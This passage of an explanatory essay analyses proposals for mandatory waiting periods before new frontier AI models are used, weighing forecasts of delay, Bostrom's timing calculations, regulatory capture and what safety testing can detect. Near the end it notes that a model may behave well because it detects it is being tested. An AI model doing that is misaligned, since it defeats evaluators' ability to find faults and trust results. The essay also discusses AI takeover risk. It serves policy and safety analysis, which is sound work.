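Under the same rule, a wait therefore sacrifices little progress when progress is slow and a lot when it is fast. Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The example exaggerates the later losses, because slower research also lengthens the doubling time.

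The estimated delays depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some waits by making many small improvements. Lifland also stresses that each figure is the median of a wide range.

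The dates of the milestones are even less certain than the delays. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the same forecasting model but assumed that AI will be slow to learn to judge whether a good test result will hold up in real use. This assumption moved the forecast date when AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is about four times the longest delay that Lifland expects from a 90-day wait.

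### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but still expects the six-week delay to matter less than a 14-day wait applied to every new model.

The main reason is the overhang, the unused research progress that builds up in the meantime. The training run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period recurs with each new model.

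Amodei, on the other hand, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right. A company that is three months ahead loses almost half its lead by waiting six weeks, even if the wait delays dangerous AI by only days. The pretraining delay is therefore an inefficient way to slow AI. It makes more sense as time for repairs, and is better judged by the staff transfers and security fixes than by the number of days.

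### Far too short?

Gould and Bostock point out that the four-month delay from a 60-day wait is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In their results, each day of that wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days, and a two-year delay almost a year. The true figures are probably higher, because each extra day of waiting seems to add less delay. With a 14-day wait, each day added 2.6 days.

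Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres per hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that people could lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude models. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14, or 84 days. Häggström meant this as a generous estimate. Because progress continues during the waits, it is more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found.

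Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, but mainly to gain time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes the group's preferred outcome, in which countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

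These critics want far more time because they think safety research needs it. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that Amodei expects to need much less time. If Lifland is right, even a 90-day wait would leave most of the safety problem unsolved. The wait could still be useful as practice, which is partly why Lifland welcomes Anthropic's trial.

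Another option is to cap the computing power used for capabilities research, as Westover and Sheffield propose. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect in the long run. By the arithmetic above, a wait has little effect until models are improving quickly, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

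### Deaths during the delay

Critics of slower AI development say that people will die waiting for the benefits, as they do when a drug trial is slow. Amodei accepts part of this argument. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom therefore compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient has to decide whether to have the operation now or wait for a safer one.

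His simplest calculation supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If it kills everyone with probability *x*, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. This compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, and hardly anyone in the debate about waiting periods is proposing never.

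A second calculation asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p*₀ be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if it arrived today, and let *r* be the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1 in 40) before superintelligence and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400) afterwards. The delay that gives people the most years of life on average is

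*T* = ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)) / *r*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The delay is best when one more month of waiting would cost as many years of life, through ordinary deaths, as it would save by making AI safer. The table gives some results of the formula.

| Risk today | Safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year | By 50 percent a year | By 90 percent a year |
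|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

In most of these cases, the best delay is longer than the four months that a 60-day wait would provide. Bostrom's argument sometimes favors haste, but here it supports Amodei's proposal unless the risk is already low and safety research is slow.

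At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die during the 126-day delay, or 0.26 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence could have saved all of them, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.26 percentage points. Bostrom assumes a death rate higher than the current one, which would raise the break-even point to about 0.9 percentage points.

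Suppose the risk is 20 percent. If safety research halves it every year, a 126-day delay would lower it by about 4 percentage points and would clearly be worthwhile. If safety research removes only a tenth of the risk every year, the same delay would lower it by 0.7 points, and the benefit of waiting would roughly equal the harm. Whether waiting is worthwhile therefore depends on how much safety researchers achieve during the delay. Amodei's rule helps a little because it restricts only capabilities research, so safety researchers could use a new model immediately.

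Several of Bostrom's assumptions favour speed. He counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. He also starts by valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one in the near future. When he gives distant years less weight, the best delay usually becomes longer, though it can become shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

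### Wait late rather than early

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the dangerous system is ready, then pause for months or a few years before putting it into wide use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up sharply once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and get help from it, and to slow later as they run out of easier problems.

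This resembles Amodei's reason for opposing a pause in 2023 and supporting slower progress now. It also favours a waiting period over a delay in pretraining, because the wait begins when there is a new model to study. Accelerated titration follows the same logic in cancer trials, but AI developers may not recognise the dangerous range until they are in it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause now.

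Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Companies might move their research to another country or hide it, a military exemption might shift AI development into secret programmes, or a temporary pause might become permanent. If nothing bad happened after an early pause, people might also be less willing to accept a later one. Most of these dangers seem small for a 60-day wait that lets research continue, but officials and companies might still treat the wait as a formality that shows they are being careful, and do little useful testing during it. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

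### A rival may not wait

A pause in a cancer trial protects its patients whatever other companies do, but an AI developer that waits alone may only lose its lead to a more careless competitor. This helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and wants a law for the rest. Lifland's figures suggest that a 14-day wait would delay a company by two to four weeks by the time AI can do most white-collar work, assuming one company is affected about as much as the whole field. A company with a lead of a few months would stay ahead after that delay, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back two to five months, which could erase its lead. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that the companies are now so close that the leader could pause only briefly before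 that happened.

A US law would solve this problem only among American companies. Amodei argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions because it is ahead of China and has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls on chips. A delay of four or five months may well fit within the American lead, but Lifland says the lead is nowhere near long enough for the many years that safety research needs.

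Anthropic has also suggested an international mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American reports that the company loosely modelled it on nuclear missile treaties, and that all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that this was not "a genuine call to slow down". The 14-day wait and the January start are some evidence against that view, but a sceptic could reasonably find them too small to be convincing.

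### The charge of regulatory capture

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit their interests. Large AI companies can afford audits and legal departments more easily than small companies can, so strict rules might protect them from new competitors.

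Sacks does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to do so without asking for anything in return. He wants companies to be liable for the harm their products cause instead of needing a government agency's approval. He also thinks the fears are exaggerated, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

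People who want regulation can share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises President Trump for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Mandatory audits could be a heavy burden for a small company. A waiting period mainly affects the company with the most capable model and gives its competitors time to catch up. Still, a wait that applies to every leading company would let them all slow down without falling behind one another. Amodei openly presents this as an advantage, writing that companies could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

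Liability, Sacks's alternative, gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can act only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei wants to add regulation and keep liability, so a careless company could still have to pay even if it had followed the rules. Keeping liability also makes his plan less convenient for Anthropic than Sacks suggests.

### Nobody can opt out

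Bostrom's comparison with surgery treats humanity as one patient who can weigh the risk and consent to it, but people would disagree about when to operate. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from early superintelligence and less to lose, while young and healthy people can wait for a safer version.

If AI companies move fast, a healthy 20-year-old faces a risk she never accepted, but if they slow down, a cancer patient who never agreed to the delay may lose the chance of a cure. A drug trial can largely avoid this conflict by letting each person decide whether to join, but an AI developer cannot limit the risk to people who accept it. This is a reason for governments to help set the pace, since they at least answer to both the healthy and the sick, though it doesn't show whether that pace should be fast or slow.

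### What a wait can catch

AI developers have one advantage over doctors in catching harm within an observation window. Treating more patients will not make a slow side effect appear sooner, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In 14 days, 10,000 copies do almost 400 years of work, so a rare fault that can occur at any moment is likely to show up.

Other problems take longer to detect. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists agent swarms, long tasks and memory as areas where stronger models may have faults that short tests miss. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on something for two months, a 14-day test cannot reveal it, however many copies of the model are tested. Cancer trials miss late side effects in the same way. annawang suggests starting with a minimum of 10 days of testing and possibly raising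 it to 90.

Unlike a drug or a wing, a model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Waiting longer will not help if testers spend the extra weeks repeating tests that the model can detect. They would need to use the time to develop better tests or study how the model works internally.

annawang's design also closes some loopholes. A company would register each version of a model with an auditor, and could use it only for safety testing until the wait was over. The rule would cover any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not escape by making many small improvements. Training could continue in the meantime. If the next version had to wait as well, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would build up unused improvements to apply all at once. When the waits overlap,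 small steps cost a developer extra testing but little extra time. In a cancer trial, by contrast, every extra dose level adds another observation window.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would count the waiting period only from the model's public release. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that building the next model is the riskier use, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not use it for that either. Millions of users would also find faults that the company's own testers had missed. But a model might be unsafe to release because criminals could misuse it, yet fairly safe in the hands of the company's own researchers. Patel's rule would also encourage companies to release a powerful model early so that the waiting period could begin, which would expose everyone to the model before anyone had learned anything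 from the wait.

Unlike the 3+3 design, a waiting period has no stopping rule, so after 60 days the company may go ahead whatever it has seen. Amodei tries to address this with separate measures, including mandatory testing and a government power to block training or use that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over every decision, because researchers cannot yet measure the risk well.

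In Bostrom's simulations, basing the length of the wait on test results also worked better than choosing a launch date without them. The simulated developer tested a system repeatedly, launched it soon if it kept passing and held it back if it kept failing. This helped even though the tests could rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge would hold a system back after a bad result.
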